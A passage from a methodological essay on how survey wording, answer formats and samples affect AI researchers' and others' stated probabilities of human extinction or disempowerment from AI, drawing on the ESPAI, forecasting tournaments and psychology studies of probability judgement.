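|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in human flourishing | Human extinction | 25% | 3% |
| Rapid growth in human flourishing | Rapid decline in human flourishing | 25% | 12% |
| An end to disease, poverty and war | Human extinction | 5% | 3% |

With the ESPAI's examples, the researcher seems to think an extremely good result is about eight times as likely as an extremely bad one, compared with only about twice as likely with either of the other pairs. This could explain some of the gap in the 2023 results, where the average was 23% for "extremely good" and 9% for "extremely bad". But researchers may also really think very good results are more likely, and the published answers aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

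The share of net optimists, 68%, should depend much less on the choice of examples. This researcher sorts futures into good and bad the same way in all three versions, and the examples only affect which futures count as extreme. The examples matter more for an expected value calculated from the answers.

It would be hard to find a good outcome that matches extinction, because extinction is permanent and people can lose anything they have gained. A survey could instead use a milder example at the bad end, such as a rapid decline in human flourishing. The good and bad ends would then match, but readers would learn less about extinction, which is what most of them want to know about.

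### The ESPAI's test of an added example

In 2023, AI Impacts tested the effect of adding an example to a different question, about how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. AI Impacts defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, and gave four examples: making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and policy research. A random half of participants also saw a fifth example, finding and reducing bias in AI models.

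Grace and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two groups' answers (1,329 people in total, p = 0.564). The averages differed by 0.03 standard deviations. The result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly a seventh of a point on the five-point answer scale, so the fifth example can't have changed the average much.

"Human extinction" could still affect answers to the value question. The bias example was one of five, while extinction is the only example in its category. Bias in AI is also familiar, so many people may already have had it in mind, and in the food studies, typical examples had less effect. Both groups saw existential risks among the examples, so the test couldn't measure the effect of mentioning them.

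Opposite reactions might also have cancelled out, leaving the average the same even if many individual answers changed. A researcher who worries about bias might want more safety research after learning that it includes bias, while one who thinks bias gets too much attention might want less. Respondents were also giving an opinion about priorities, which they may hold more firmly than a probability they have never had to estimate.

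### Does the survey take extinction too seriously?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to many of the survey's questions, not just this example. He was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them are "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some have respondents assume that HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to these questions could support alarming conclusions. He would prefer to fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

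The complaint about assuming HLMI is fairly weak, because readers can allow for the possibility that it never arrives. Dietterich's objection to the mention of extinction is stronger. People usually assume that what a question mentions is relevant, so a researcher who sees "human extinction" on the form may conclude that other experts take it seriously and hesitate to answer 0. But the example can't have forced anyone to give a high number, and 42% of participants gave "extremely bad" a probability below 5%.

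Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should measure whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she responds to the idea that people left the survey because they disapproved of its focus on existential risk. She points out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing extinction mentioned, even as an example. The direct extinction questions came at the end.

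This reply is only partly convincing. The list of risks that Grace and colleagues published also includes a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe, and such systems becoming very powerful and reducing humans' role in decisions. These are hardly everyday risks, and they belong to the perspective that Dietterich complains about. The reply also doesn't apply to the other half of the participants, who saw the example without rating these risks first.

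The example might affect who takes part as well as how they answer. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Extinction first came up on the third page, so AI Impacts thinks many of them had probably left before they saw it. If all 492 had left because of the example and would have put 0% on "extremely bad", counting them would lower the average from 9% to 7.6%. The share of people giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%, though the spread of opinion would look much the same. This calculation leaves out people who knew the survey from earlier years and never opened it.

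Anyone could use the public data to test whether rating these risks first changed the answers. About 1,350 people rated the risks first, and a similar number did not. If the standard deviation of the answers for "extremely bad" is around 15 percentage points, comparing the two groups would probably detect a difference of 1.6 points or more.

Both groups saw "e.g. human extinction", so comparing them can't directly measure the effect of the example, but it might give weak evidence about whether the example narrowed how people read "extremely bad". The list of risks includes authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations, so people who had just rated it had a reason to consider dictatorships when judging that category. If they gave it a higher probability than the other group did, the example may have led the other group to leave such futures out. But the list might also have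 made people more pessimistic in general. The probabilities they gave to "on balance bad" would help distinguish these explanations, because moving dictatorships into the worst category should lower those probabilities, while general pessimism should not.

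## Defining the bad event, its cause and its time limit

Asking directly about human extinction removes some of the doubt over what belongs in "extremely bad". But whoever writes the question still has to decide exactly which event counts, how AI has to cause it, and by when. The ESPAI has used three versions of its extinction question, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each participant saw only one version, chosen at random. Grace and colleagues report these results:

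| Cause and time limit | Year | People | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 10% |
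| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% |

Grace and colleagues wanted to learn from the versions both what researchers expect and how much the wording matters. Learning both at once is hard because answers to two versions could differ for either reason. But when one event includes another, we at least know which should get the higher probability.

The answers about the time limit pass this test. Extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time, and its mean was 1.8 points lower. Taken at face value, the two means put almost nine-tenths of the risk in the next century. That fits the forecast of HLMI by 2047 better than the forecast of full automation by 2116. The difference may also be small because some respondents paid little attention to the time limit, which was only a few words at the end of a long sentence.

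Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Terrorists could use AI to design a virus, for example, or AI could help to start a nuclear war. The general version covers all of these causes, so its mean should be at least as high as that of the loss-of-control version. Instead, it was 3.2 points lower in 2023 and 4.8 points lower in 2022.

No participant saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the result weakens an argument in the AI Impacts FAQ that anyone who answers at least 5% to a narrower version also gives at least 5% to extinction from AI in general, since answers evidently don't always follow that logic. The conclusion that the median is at least 5% still holds, because half of the participants got the general version and their median was 5%.

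### Could it be chance?

The standard deviations let us check whether the luck of the draw could have produced the gap. The standard error of a difference between two means is

√(SD₁² ÷ n₁ + SD₂² ÷ n₂)

For 2023, the standard error is √(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661), or about 1.2 points. The gap of 3.2 points is 2.7 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. For 2022, with far fewer people, the standard error is about 2.7 points. The gap of 4.8 points is only 1.8 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 8% of the time. Combining the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of 3.5 points with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.6, so the gap is probably real.

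The gap also understates how much the wording matters. If people had answered consistently, the loss-of-control version would have had the lower mean. If researchers think a quarter of the extinction risk from AI comes from misuse and other causes, a consistent mean for loss of control would be about 12%, and the wording would have added seven points rather than three.

The medians make the difference look much bigger, since 10% is twice 5% while the mean rose by only a fifth. This is mostly because people give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once about half of the group answers 10% or more. In 2023, 51.4% of those who got the loss-of-control version gave at least 10%, which is about 340 of 661 people. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. (The text of the paper describes this group as giving more than 10%, but then the median would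 have been above 10% too. The label on the chart, "10% or higher", must be the right one.)

### Why naming a cause can raise the answer

The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly. The average estimate was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a Californian earthquake.

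Professional forecasters made a bigger mistake of the same kind. They gave an average probability of 0.14% to the United States and the Soviet Union breaking off diplomatic relations, and 0.47% to both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

The ESPAI result looks similar, in that an outcome that is hard to imagine seems more likely once the question describes how it could happen. The effect is smaller than in either of these experiments, perhaps because the general version already names AI as the cause. The term "conjunction fallacy" names the mistake but doesn't explain why people make it.

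Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description brings some evidence to mind, which gives it a certain amount of support, s. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is then

P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose that "AI advances cause extinction" has a support of 1 in a researcher's mind and "they don't" has a support of 6. The researcher answers 1 ÷ 7, or 14%. If the words "human inability to control" remind them of arguments they hadn't been thinking about, support for extinction might rise to 1.5, and the answer would become 1.5 ÷ 7.5, or 20%. If the question instead described several ways in which things could turn out fine, support for the alternative might rise from 6 to 9, and the answer would fall from 14% to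 10%.

So support theory allows a part to seem likelier than the whole, but only if people don't think of that part when they read the general description. This seems a little unlikely for AI researchers, since anyone who has followed the debate about AI and extinction has heard of machines escaping human control and may well think of it first. It is more plausible for the many participants who had hardly considered the subject. If the theory is right, the gap between the two versions should be largest among those participants, and the public data could be used to check this.

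Other evidence on the theory is mixed. In the experiments described earlier, naming typical members of a category didn't make the category seem more likely. Support theory also predicts that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) reports totals both above and below 100%. We therefore can't assume that people who give extinction a 16% chance would give survival an 84% chance if asked about survival instead.

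A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve a fallacy, is that some respondents may have misread the question. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound as if the inability is a given. A hurried respondent might therefore estimate how likely extinction is *if* we can't control AI. Someone who thinks we probably can control it would then give a much higher number than their overall estimate. If only one in ten read the question this way and answered 50% on average, while everyone else averaged 16%, the mean would be 19.4%, as it was in 2023.

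This misreading seems at least as plausible an explanation as support theory, and both could contribute. The published figures can't distinguish between them. A question about the chance that humans lose control of AI *and* that this causes extinction would still name the cause but would be harder to misread.

### A wider category with lower answers

Answers to the value question are puzzling in a similar way. Although "extremely bad" includes extinction, its mean probability in 2023 was 9.0%, lower than the mean for any extinction question. The share of people who gave at least 10% was also lower, at 38% compared with 41% to 51% for the extinction questions.

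This time people could contradict themselves, because nearly everyone answered both the value question and one of the extinction questions. Of those asked about extinction through loss of control, 51.4% gave it at least a 10% chance, while 37.8% of everyone who answered the value question gave "extremely bad" at least 10%. So at least about one in seven of those asked about loss of control must have given 10% or more to extinction and less than 10% to "extremely bad". This assumes only that they answered the value question like everyone else, as they should with random assignment.

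Some of these people may have had a good reason, since the extinction questions also cover AI weaker than HLMI. But this weaker AI would have to be extremely dangerous to explain the whole difference. Suppose there is a 90% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 9% chance of extinction if it does. This contributes 8.1 percentage points to the total risk. To reach the mean of 16.2%, the other 8.1 points would have to come from the 10% of cases where HLMI never exists, and weaker AI would have to cause extinction in 81% of them.

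The format is a better explanation. The value question lists four alternatives to an extremely bad outcome, while an extinction question leaves the alternative unnamed. Support theory and partition dependence both predict that listing the alternatives will lower the probability people give to the bad outcome. In the earlier example, where people gave 20% weight to an even split, a yes-or-no format raised the mean from 9% to 15%, which is most of the gap.

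The extinction question's position in the survey may also have contributed. It came at the end, after some participants had read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may carry out our instructions to the letter and still not do what we meant. Reading an argument for taking the danger seriously could easily have raised their estimates of it.

All this weakens Grace and colleagues' inference that "extremely bad" mostly meant extinction or something equally severe, which they based on the similar answers to the two kinds of question. A researcher could have given "extremely bad" a 9% chance while thinking mostly of wars and dictatorships, and still have answered 10% to the extinction question.

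Katja Grace was more cautious in the AI Impacts FAQ in 2025, where she wrote that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low. She also warned that calling the results a "risk of extinction" could mislead people, because "extinction" may make them think of different causes. Her caution seems right, and it applies to the extinction questions as well as the value question.

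### What "disempowerment" adds

AI Impacts added "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people were still alive. Without these words, a respondent could exclude a future in which an AI keeps a few thousand people in something like a zoo. Adding an alternative can't make the event less likely, so the phrase should raise respondents' estimates, but we can't tell by how much because every version of the question includes it.

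The phrase also brings back a problem that naming an event was supposed to solve, because disempowerment is partly a matter of opinion, whereas "extinction" has a fairly clear meaning. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The comments of the 59 people whose answers are public show how differently they understood disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. A third wondered how much control most of us have over our time even now.

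The ESPAI's wording is stricter, because the disempowerment has to be as permanent and severe as extinction. But respondents have to decide what is that severe, and they may still disagree about whether a comfortable life without any say in what happens would count. If they include futures that they don't consider extremely bad, that would also help explain why the extinction questions got higher answers than the value question.

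A stricter definition avoids some of this vagueness but excludes futures that many people worry about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

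One participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, partly because they now put more weight on futures in which AI takes over but humans don't immediately die out. They gave takeover without extinction a 10% chance. With the ESPAI's wording, this change of mind might not have affected their answer. Another participant raised their forecast after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later. They then lowered it again after working out that an output below $1 trillion would mean that at least 85% of people had died. This participant misjudged the definition after weeks of study, so a respondent who spends a quarter of an hour on a whole survey can misjudge one too.

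### Fewer people or worse lives

The 22 participants were split evenly between a concerned group and a sceptical group. The concerned group were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also had both groups forecast a wider range of outcomes, including disasters short of extinction.

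One definition of the bad event was a fall in the world's population to less than half its 2023 level. Others used life evaluation, the 0-to-10 score people give their own lives in the surveys behind the *World Happiness Report*. A future counted as bad if the median country's score fell below 4. The median country at the time was Bolivia, with 5.7.

| Outcome | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
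|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Population more than halves by 2100, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Life evaluation below 4 by 2100, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
| Life evaluation below 4 by 2100, mainly through misaligned AI, accidents or side effects | 1% | 2.5% |
| Extinction or any of these other disasters by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
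| Extinction or any of these other disasters within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

For existential catastrophe, the concerned group's median is about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of disasters, it is less than five times as high, and over a thousand years the two groups nearly agree. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less when the event is broader and the period is longer.

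The broader event reduces the disagreement if we measure it by the ratio of the groups' medians, but increases it if we measure it by the difference, which grows from about 20 percentage points to 27. The difference is probably more useful than the ratio to a government that wants to know how much more one group would pay than the other to prevent these disasters. Only the longer period reduces both measures, because the sceptics expect most of their disasters after 2100. They put 12% on the following century and 20% on the eight centuries after that, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned group.

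The sceptics were also more pessimistic than the other group about life evaluation. A survey that asked only about a surveillance state that makes people miserable would have made them look like the more worried group. Each group had only 11 people, and some answers are missing, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But a reader who saw only the sceptics' 0.12% would not guess that they also see a 4% chance of AI being used to ruin life in most of the world.

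We can measure life evaluation, so two researchers who disagree about whether a future is "extremely bad" can still agree on whether Bolivia's score has fallen below 4. But it leaves out things people care about. A population that has lost all influence over its future could still be very contented and so get a high score. People living in fear of a surveillance state might also not answer honestly.

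Rosenberg and colleagues also tried to measure power directly, by asking when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, although both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* notes that participants wouldn't necessarily regard this displacement as bad. We can forecast power, population and life evaluation separately, but none of them alone measures how good the future will be.

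### How much value the future loses

A survey can also define the bad event by comparing the future with what it might have been. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because of too little technical research on AI safety, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Among the 44 people who replied, the median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

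This event can happen without anyone dying. A future in which humanity flourishes for a billion years but achieves only 85% of what it could have would clearly be "extremely good" in the ESPAI's value question. In Bensinger's survey, it might count as a catastrophe, depending on what "drastically" means. Bensinger would count a loss of 10% of humanity's potential, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for futures in which most of that potential is gone. One respondent said they had tried to split the difference between a great future that could have been much better and the destruction of the world.

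Bensinger thought the threshold wouldn't matter much to people who expect an AI failure to destroy nearly everything of value. That is probably true, but it means the question is clearest to those who are most pessimistic.

The causes were also hard to interpret. One respondent gave 50% to AI not doing what its deployers intended, and explained that this included futures in which humanity never builds AI advanced enough to reach its potential. They said their answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. That 35-point gap is far larger than the differences between the means of the three ESPAI versions.

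A second survey that year went to many of the same organisations and asked about an "existential catastrophe due to AI", which included catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse as well as by AI that doesn't do what people intend. The 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. These were lower than the answers to Bensinger's second question, although the broader range of causes should have made them higher.

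Differences in who replied explain part of this gap. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other survey, and they gave very high probabilities. Without them and the people who named no employer, answers to Bensinger's second question still had a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. The rest of the gap may come from the wording, the way each survey collected the probabilities, or chance, since both surveys were small.

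### Separating the sample from the wording

Surveys with different wordings usually also have different respondents, so differences in their results may come from the people rather than the wording. The summit survey helps separate the two because its question resembles the ESPAI's 100-year version, while its respondents are leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. Kestin and Soares (2026) give another comparison in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed people who came to a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the ESPAI's general version with an added assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded".

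| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Second survey, 2021 | 75 people working on AI risk | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
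| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on AI risk | Drastic loss of value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | 89 people, before the talk | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, with companies unimpeded | 40–60% | 51% |

The summit's question differs from the ESPAI's in three ways. It doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI would count. It doesn't require the disempowerment to be as severe as extinction. And it covers only about 74 years instead of 100. The first two differences should raise the answers and the third should lower them. To explain the gap between the means, they would together have to shift the mean by 20 points, which is about four times the largest difference between any two ESPAI versions.

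That seems unlikely, when the samples differ so obviously. People who think extinction is very improbable don't usually make a career of preventing it. We also don't need AI's rapid progress between 2023 and 2026 to explain why this community gives higher numbers than AI researchers in general, although that progress could have made everyone more worried. People working on AI risk were already giving medians between 10% and 30% in 2021, before ChatGPT.

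The Harvard audience's median was around ten times that of the ESPAI participants who got nearly the same question. The added assumption probably raised it. The answer options may have raised it too, because the middle one of the seven ranges was 40–60%, an easy choice for someone who has no idea. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with that title, which must have mattered more. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the same people's mean had risen by six points, twice the gap between the ESPAI's answers on extinction from AI in general and on extinction through loss of control. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after hearing the speaker, though.

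Nearly all the questions in the table are about extinction, disempowerment or something close to them, so these comparisons show only that the sample matters more than modest changes of wording. Asking about a much broader event can greatly change the answers of people who think extinction is almost impossible. When Rosenberg and colleagues added a halved population and miserable lives to the list of disasters, the concerned group's median rose from 20% to 35%, while the sceptics' median became more than sixty times as high. Many ESPAI participants gave extinction a probability of 1% or less, and a broader question might reveal that some of them are quite worried about AI.

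## Collecting small probabilities

An ESPAI participant who gives extinction a 1% chance may mean one in a hundred, or may mean "almost certainly not" and have typed the smallest whole number above zero. The difference matters a lot to anyone who weights extinction heavily. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment in which the typical answer fell by a factor of several hundred thousand when people answered in another format.

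### The 1-in-X experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various global disasters. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) summarises the results. The institute also asked the same questions of 912 college graduates, who at first answered in percentages, as the forecasters had.

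The researchers then went back to people from this sample and showed them ten events with known probabilities. The list included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people had to fill in X so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. These were the median answers:

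| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after the list | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People sometimes mix up the two risks by comparing the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, which makes the effect look twice as big as it was. The 5% is also unrelated to the ESPAI's median of 5%, which came from AI researchers and covered only the risk from AI.

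The experiment changed two things at once, the number format and the list of events, so we can't tell which of them lowered the answers. Separating them would take four randomly chosen groups, and the institute has published results for only two of the four combinations. For extinction from any cause, they are:

| | No list | List of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | ? |
| 1 in X | ? | 1 in 15 million |

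Suppose the missing groups had answered 0.01% (when asked for a percentage, with the list) and 1 in 1,000 (when asked for "1 in X", without the list). The list alone would then have lowered the answer 500-fold and the format alone 50-fold. If the two effects multiplied, together they would have lowered it 25,000-fold. The actual fall was 30 times larger, so in this example each change would also strengthen the other's effect.

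Using separate groups would solve another problem. The graduates had already answered once, and people asked again with a list of tiny probabilities may suspect that the researchers thought their first answer was too high.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One guessed it was the examples and offered to bet on it. Another thought the format would matter even with few examples, because most percentages we see in everyday life are between 5% and 95%, while we mostly hear "1 in X" about things like lotteries.

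An older experiment suggests that the format alone can have a large effect. For *Judged Lethality* (1983), Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked one group of people how many of every 100,000 people with various conditions die of them. They asked another group how many survive for each one who dies, which is close to asking for 1 in X. For heart attacks, the first group's typical answer was about 13,000 deaths per 100,000, while the second group's was equivalent to about 130. The true figure was around 16,000, so the second group's much lower answer was also much less accurate. So we shouldn't assume that the graduates' second answers were closer to the truth than their first, or closer to what they believed.

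### Whole numbers and rounding

People tend to think of percentages as whole numbers, which makes some answers of 0 or 1 hard to interpret. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer tested a remedy in *Assessing Small Non-Zero Perceptions of Chance* (2011). They asked people about their chances of catching swine flu and dying from it, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1% got a second question with finer options in that range. Fewer people then answered 0, because some who had first done so had a small risk in mind, and the revised answers better predicted people's attitudes and behaviour.

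But people can still give tiny numbers as percentages. In the institute's published data, the same graduates' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%. Some ESPAI participants seem to have used decimals too. For the extinction question with a 100-year limit, the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points. Since people usually give round numbers, this range probably ran from 0.1% to 20%, in which case about a quarter of participants answered 0.1% or less.

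Further up the scale, people round more coarsely. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, 2010) found that most answers from older Americans were multiples of five, with finer answers near 0 and 100. An answer of 5% could therefore stand for a belief of 3% or 7%. It couldn't stand for a belief of one in a million if people round to the nearest multiple of five, because that belief would round to 0.

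Rounding also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events and found that this made them less accurate, particularly those of the best forecasters. Most of the forecasts were about events with a reasonable chance of happening, so the result doesn't show whether anyone can usefully distinguish 0.01% from 0.001%.

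AI researchers' mathematical training may not help them much with very small probabilities. According to UMass Medical School's *Effective communication of risk and uncertainty with non experts*, experts handle percentages better than other people because they can convert them into frequencies in their heads, but they still tend not to distinguish well between very small ones. Its example is 0.017%, which is like picking out one student from a university's new intake, and 0.000014%, which is like picking out one person from the whole of Massachusetts.

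### When 50% means "no idea"

Some people who answer 50% mean something like "who knows?" rather than that the event is as likely as not. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin et al., 2000) found that people gave fewer 50s when asked what percentage of a population something would happen to than when asked about the chance for one person. We can't easily reword a question about extinction in this way because there is only one humanity.

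A follow-up question can show whether someone who answers 50% means even odds or doesn't know. For *Measuring Risk Perceptions* (2012), Bruine de Bruin and Katherine Carman asked people how likely they were to be alive in ten years, then asked whether that answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know.

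Answers like this can raise a mean a lot without affecting the median. If one in twenty ESPAI participants typed 50 for extinction but would have settled on 5% after some thought, the mean would be 2.25 points too high. The effect should be smaller for the value question, because "fifty-fifty" is a less natural answer when there are five boxes to fill in. That difference might explain a little of the gap between the mean for "extremely bad" and the higher means for extinction.

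Another precaution is to define the numbers in advance. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports on a survey that told respondents that 50% means equally likely and unlikely, and that 0% means certain not to happen. A drawback of defining 0% this way is that respondents who think something is nearly impossible can no longer answer 0, and those who think in whole numbers will answer 1.

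### Anchors and overstatement

The list of rare events gave the graduates a sense of scale, but it may also have pulled their answers towards the numbers on it. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found such an effect in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of many causes, after telling some that about 50,000 die in motor accidents and others that about 1,000 die from electrocution. The first group gave higher estimates for the other causes, although both figures were true and neither was meant as a hint.

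The institute found signs of the same thing. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the economist who led the tournament study, says that his team went back to the public with a list that left out the rarest events, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. Someone who answers this way will seem to see a thousand times as much risk when the lowest number is 1 in 10,000 as when it is 1 in 10 million. Karger points out that these people may be poor at judging small chances, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

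Asking for more than one number may reduce anchoring. In an experiment with 732 people, Holm and colleagues (2024) found that anchoring was weaker when people gave whole distributions. The value question asks for a distribution of sorts, whereas an extinction question asks for one number.

People also tend to overstate small probabilities even without an anchor. In the 1978 study, they overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism and underestimated deaths from common ones such as heart disease. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked about them. Because surveys ask about such events, we should expect respondents to overstate small probabilities more often than they neglect them.

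Careless answers also raise the mean of small probabilities, because a probability can't be lower than 0. Suppose a hundred people all think an event has a 0.1% chance, but ten of them misread the question and answer 20%. The median is still 0.1%, but the mean is 2.1%, about twenty times too high, and no careless low answer could cancel this out.

### Does 5% mean something much smaller?

If college graduates' answers can drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million, perhaps the AI researchers who answered 5% would have given a tiny number too. Katja Grace gives four reasons to doubt this in the AI Impacts FAQ.

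Someone who believes in a chance of 0.0001% and feels they should enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. In other surveys, both AI researchers and the US public have been willing to answer 1% for things they find very unlikely. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports that AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that some AI system already had subjective experience in 2024. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that the US public's most common answer for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 1%, although the median was around 15%.

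This reply works well against the idea that people round a precise belief badly, but less well if they start with only a vague feeling that extinction is "very unlikely, but not impossible" and have to turn it into a number. 5% may seem to fit that feeling on a form that asks for percentages, but may seem absurdly high next to the odds of a lightning strike. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15%.

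Grace's second reason is that many respondents gave much higher numbers. If 5% really means less than 1%, she asks, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? It would also be strange if many researchers really thought the risk was above 10% but hardly any thought it was about 5%.

Errors in the low answers affect some statistics more than others. In the 2023 value question, 38% of participants gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, including a tenth of all participants who gave it at least 25%. If we accept these answers and count everyone else's as zero, the mean is still at least 5.3%, compared with the reported 9%. Grace wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but she says this would have almost no effect on the mean and none on the median.

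The median is more fragile if answers of 5% are also in doubt. About 58% of participants answered 5% or more, so the median would drop below 5% if just one in seven of them really meant something smaller. If everyone who answered between 5% and 10% meant practically zero, it would probably fall to 1% or 2%. If answers of 10% or more are taken at face value, the median would fall to one in a million only if four-fifths of the remaining participants held beliefs that small.

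Something similar could have happened in the 1-in-X experiment. If 51 out of 101 graduates first gave AI extinction a chance of 2% or less and then switched to 1 in 30 million, while the other 50 gave it 10% or more and kept their answers, the median could fall 600,000-fold. So the published medians don't show that people with high estimates abandoned them, and they are compatible with Grace's view that people who answer 50% usually mean it.

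Her third reason is that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and it is extreme and surprising. Even if it turned out to be real and common, we still wouldn't know whether the lower answers were more reliable. Both points are fair, and the heart-attack estimates illustrate the second well. But similar experiments on other risks make it less surprising that format matters, even if the size of this effect is extraordinary.

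Finally, Grace argues that if people kept to the lower numbers, those who think a lot about AI risk should often have lowered their estimates, since they would have come across other rare events. Their estimates were similar to other people's or somewhat higher. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because worry may have led them to think about the subject. Thinking about AI is also quite different from comparing its risks with those of lightning.

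The tournament offers better evidence for her conclusion. Its participants spent months forecasting many kinds of disaster, including some they considered extremely unlikely. According to Karger, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' fall is substantial but far smaller than the graduates'. However, they may have stuck to their first answers partly out of pride. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group changed the other's views much, and suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being proved wrong.

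### Would experts react the same way?

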